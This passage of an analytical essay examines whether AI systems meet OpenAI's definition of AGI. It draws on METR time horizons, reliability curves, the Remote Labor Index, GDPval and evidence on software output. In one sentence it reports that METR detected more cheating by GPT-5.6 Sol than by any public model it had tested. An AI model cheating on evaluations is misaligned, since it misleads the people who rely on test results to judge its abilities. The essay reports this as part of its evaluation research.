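3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success for any task length. The curve uses the logarithm of the length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from 10 hours to 20.
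4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts success four times in five.

Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and most can be scored automatically. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to each project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours, rather than what someone who already knows the code could do.

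Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for some well-known models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It doubled about every five months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6.

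Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from these numbers, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small, biased sample of people doing them. That is too strong. If these people all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The objection more seriously weakens claims about a particular length, such as "this model can do a day's work".

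### From 12 hours to 20 seconds

Huxiu reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. These figures are doubtful. METR's list, as of its May 2026 update, has no entry for Astra. METR also estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 seven months before Astra's launch, so Huxiu may have attributed an older model's results to Astra. The two figures are still useful for showing how the curve works.

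If a task takes a person time *t* and the system's 50% horizon is *h*, the predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 12 hours and *p* at 80% for a 70-minute task, β is about 0.59. The rest of the curve follows.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 19 seconds | 99% |
| 18 minutes | 90% |
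| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

A system with these results would finish slightly more than half of tasks that take a full working day, but would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 20 seconds. The 20-second figure assumes that the curve keeps its shape far from the tasks used to fit it, which there is good reason to doubt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. He found that difficulty is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A three-minute task is nearly as hard for AI as a 30-minute one, so a system whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

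METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. If 2 tasks in 100 were impossible because of a mistake in the instructions, even a perfect system could not reach 99%.

A time horizon is also not the time a system can work alone, although Huxiu describes it that way. METR says that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Working unsupervised for longer is not always a good sign, either. In an OpenAI demonstration that Huxiu describes, a user changing careers asked for a job-search website. The previous model worked for 13 minutes and delivered a site, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the user was moving into.

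### Why reliability matters

People who say AGI already exists often cite the hardest thing a model has done, while sceptics point to how often it fails at ordinary things. The curve shows that both can be right about the same model. The failure rate matters especially for OpenAI's definition, because a "highly autonomous" system has to complete many tasks in a row. If a system has an 80% chance of completing each task, it will finish a job of ten tasks only about 11% of the time. At 99% per task, it will finish about 90% of the time.

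This calculation assumes that failures are random, which is only partly true. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could hand those over and rely on the results, but the employer would then be doing the sorting. A highly autonomous system would have to identify the tasks it was likely to fail and ask for help with them.

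METR leaves out failed human attempts when it times a task, so its horizons don't show whether a system is less reliable than the professionals it is compared with. If those professionals fail a third of the eight-hour tasks, a system that succeeds on 56% of them is not far behind. Plotting the human success rate on the same chart would settle this, and would be more relevant to the charter than a 99% horizon.

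### When the long tasks run out

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. According to Lee, the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The data on how long people take is also weak for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) released an enlarged set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

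Small choices in the analysis make a large difference. In March, METR's post on its modelling assumptions (2026) explained that correcting one statistical mistake had reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. In June, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) reported that METR had detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness, and that the result depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

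Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's measurement range in May, and METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. Some forecasters instead extrapolate from the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, their rule of thumb is that five extra points on the index double the 80% horizon. Claude Fable 5.2 scores about 23 points more than GPT-5, so by that rule its horizon should be roughly 25 times as long. Nobody has confirmed this with tasks of that length, and the rule is based on models that did much shorter tasks.

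METR's other remedy is to find harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, an update with new tasks relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that AI continued to improve exponentially at some of them. Models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

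Judgement is harder both to test and to train. Developers can automatically reward a model for code that runs, but they may have to wait months to learn whether a new line of research was worth pursuing. If this explains the gap, the gap could last longer than those in coding and mathematics did.

### The same measure on real work

METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by factors of hundreds or thousands. Its paper *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar growth there but horizons of quite different lengths. A single figure for all work would therefore leave out most of what an employer needs to know.

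Even within software, agents do much worse on real work than on test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeeded at tasks that its own researchers gave them. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

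Naam calculates that AI is 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for unclear requests and broken tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. Naam concludes that the famous charts greatly overstate what AI can do in a real workplace.

Much of that difference may come from how each side times the work. METR times people who have never seen the project, and an expert in the field might do the same task up to ten times faster. A task that counts as 100 minutes for METR could then count as 10 minutes inside OpenAI. Removing a factor of ten would still leave large gaps, of about threefold and fourfold. The remaining difference is probably real. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than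 when software checks it, because code can pass every automatic test and still be unfit for use.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on jobs that clients paid freelancers to do, which avoids the problem of choosing realistic tasks. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects in areas such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the percentage of projects on which the judges consider the agent's work at least as good.

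The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This is a large gain in 13 months, and test preparation is unlikely to explain it, because the projects are so different from one another. But Astra's score is less than half of what Huxiu's figures for it would predict for tasks of 11.5 hours. The criteria for success are narrower in METR's tasks than in freelance work, where a client wants files that open, drawings that agree with each other and a film without glitches, and a single obvious fault can lose the commission.

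AI systems score much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of paid work. Professionals from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy wrote the tasks, basing them on work they had produced in their jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare an AI's version with a person's, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer. In September 2025, the best model won or tied in about 48% of comparisons. Soon afterwards, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 reached 83% on GDPval in March 2026.

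The difference probably has more to do with the form of the work than with the length of the tasks, since an average GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, slides and spreadsheets, which language models are good at, while the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of video, sound and 3D design. GDPval tasks also come with clear instructions and all the necessary material, whereas in many real jobs a large part of the work is figuring out what the client wants and finding the right files.

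OpenAI published no GDPval score for Astra, as EconoTimes (2026) points out. The omission is odd because the launch began with talk of an AGI era, and GDPval is the company's own test most directly tied to its definition of AGI. OpenAI did report other results for professional work. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step process. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 18.1% on AutomationBench. These scores show rapid progress, but they aren't percentages of human performance, so they cannot show that Astra outperforms people.

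### More code than software

If AI can do so much of a programmer's work, there should be far more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match either. In the same year, He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, and the firm did not have to undo a larger share of them. This suggests that quality held up, but it is weaker evidence about output, because developers who have to submit twice as many changes can split the same work into smaller pieces.

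One explanation is that AI is not general enough. It writes code well but is worse at deciding what to build or noticing that a feature will annoy customers. Another is slow adoption. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) argues that a record time horizon won't by itself persuade firms to hand over control. A third is that something other than AI is the bottleneck, such as the people who have to review all the new code.

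Bottlenecks alone could produce numbers like these. Suppose that writing code takes up 35% of the work on a release, an invented but plausible figure, and that AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase). The other 65% takes as long as before, so the whole release takes about 78% of the original time, and a team can put out 29% more releases.

Bottlenecks in reviewing code, testing products and talking to customers can still count against a claim that AI has reached AGI. These tasks are economically valuable work too, and a system that met OpenAI's definition should be able to do most of them. A bottleneck is a sign of weak generality if a firm gives an agent these tasks and the agent fails, but it is not evidence either way if the firm never lets the agent try or the law requires a person to sign off.

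The most informative cases are therefore those where people were eager to hand over the work. OpenAI has every reason to use its own agents, and they still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. Huxiu describes a small San Francisco shop whose owners let an AI run it. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave uncritically, and lost $62,000 in four months. Many new shops run by people also lose money, so the loss proves little, but slow adoption did not cause the mistakes. Weak generality is clearly part of the explanation, and for software releases, bottlenecks probably are too.

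Employment figures are harder to interpret. According to Huxiu, a survey by the European Central Bank found that firms that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. Both could happen if AI replaces beginners and makes experienced workers more productive but can't do the experienced workers' jobs.

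### Can anyone measure "most economically valuable work"?

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 measuring progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His Employment Test is one of the older proposals that the AGI Society lists, and it is close to OpenAI's definition. To apply it, someone has to list the jobs and decide how much each one counts. Suppose a system outperforms people in 60 out of 100 occupations, but those 60 employ 45% of workers and pay 55% of wages. The system outperforms people at most work if we count occupations or wages, but not if we count workers.

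Counting physical work makes the standard much harder to meet. The charter does not exclude such work, but all the tests described here do. If physical tasks made up a third of the value of all work, a system that could do none of them would have to outperform people at three quarters of the rest to reach half of the total.

Jobs also change in response to the technology. If AI takes over half of what accountants do, the price of that half will fall, and accountants will spend their time on the other half. A survey a few years later might then find that people are still better at most of what employers pay accountants to do. If the definition of AGI always refers to current work, AI could keep improving without meeting it. The remedy is to base the definition on the jobs that existed at a set date. A natural choice would be 2018, when OpenAI wrote its charter.

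"Outperform" is ambiguous as well, because an employer cares about cost as much as quality. METR has tried to combine the two in an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though it considers this figure very uncertain. The six AI models tested could spend up to $10,000 per attempt, and their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. AI was therefore better value than people only for small improvements, if at all. The best models in the trial, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are no longer the leading ones.

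The definition can still be tested. Researchers could fix a list of jobs, weight them by wages, and have professionals judge complete pieces of work. This would produce a rough percentage, and 10% or 90% would be a clear enough answer, but current results lie between those extremes. On GDPval, AI already matches or beats professionals at most of the office tasks covered, while on the Remote Labor Index it still falls short on most freelance projects. The index is closer to what the charter describes, because a highly autonomous system would have to deliver whole projects and not just good answers to well-prepared questions. But the best score on the index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in little more than a year, so it may soon pass 50%.
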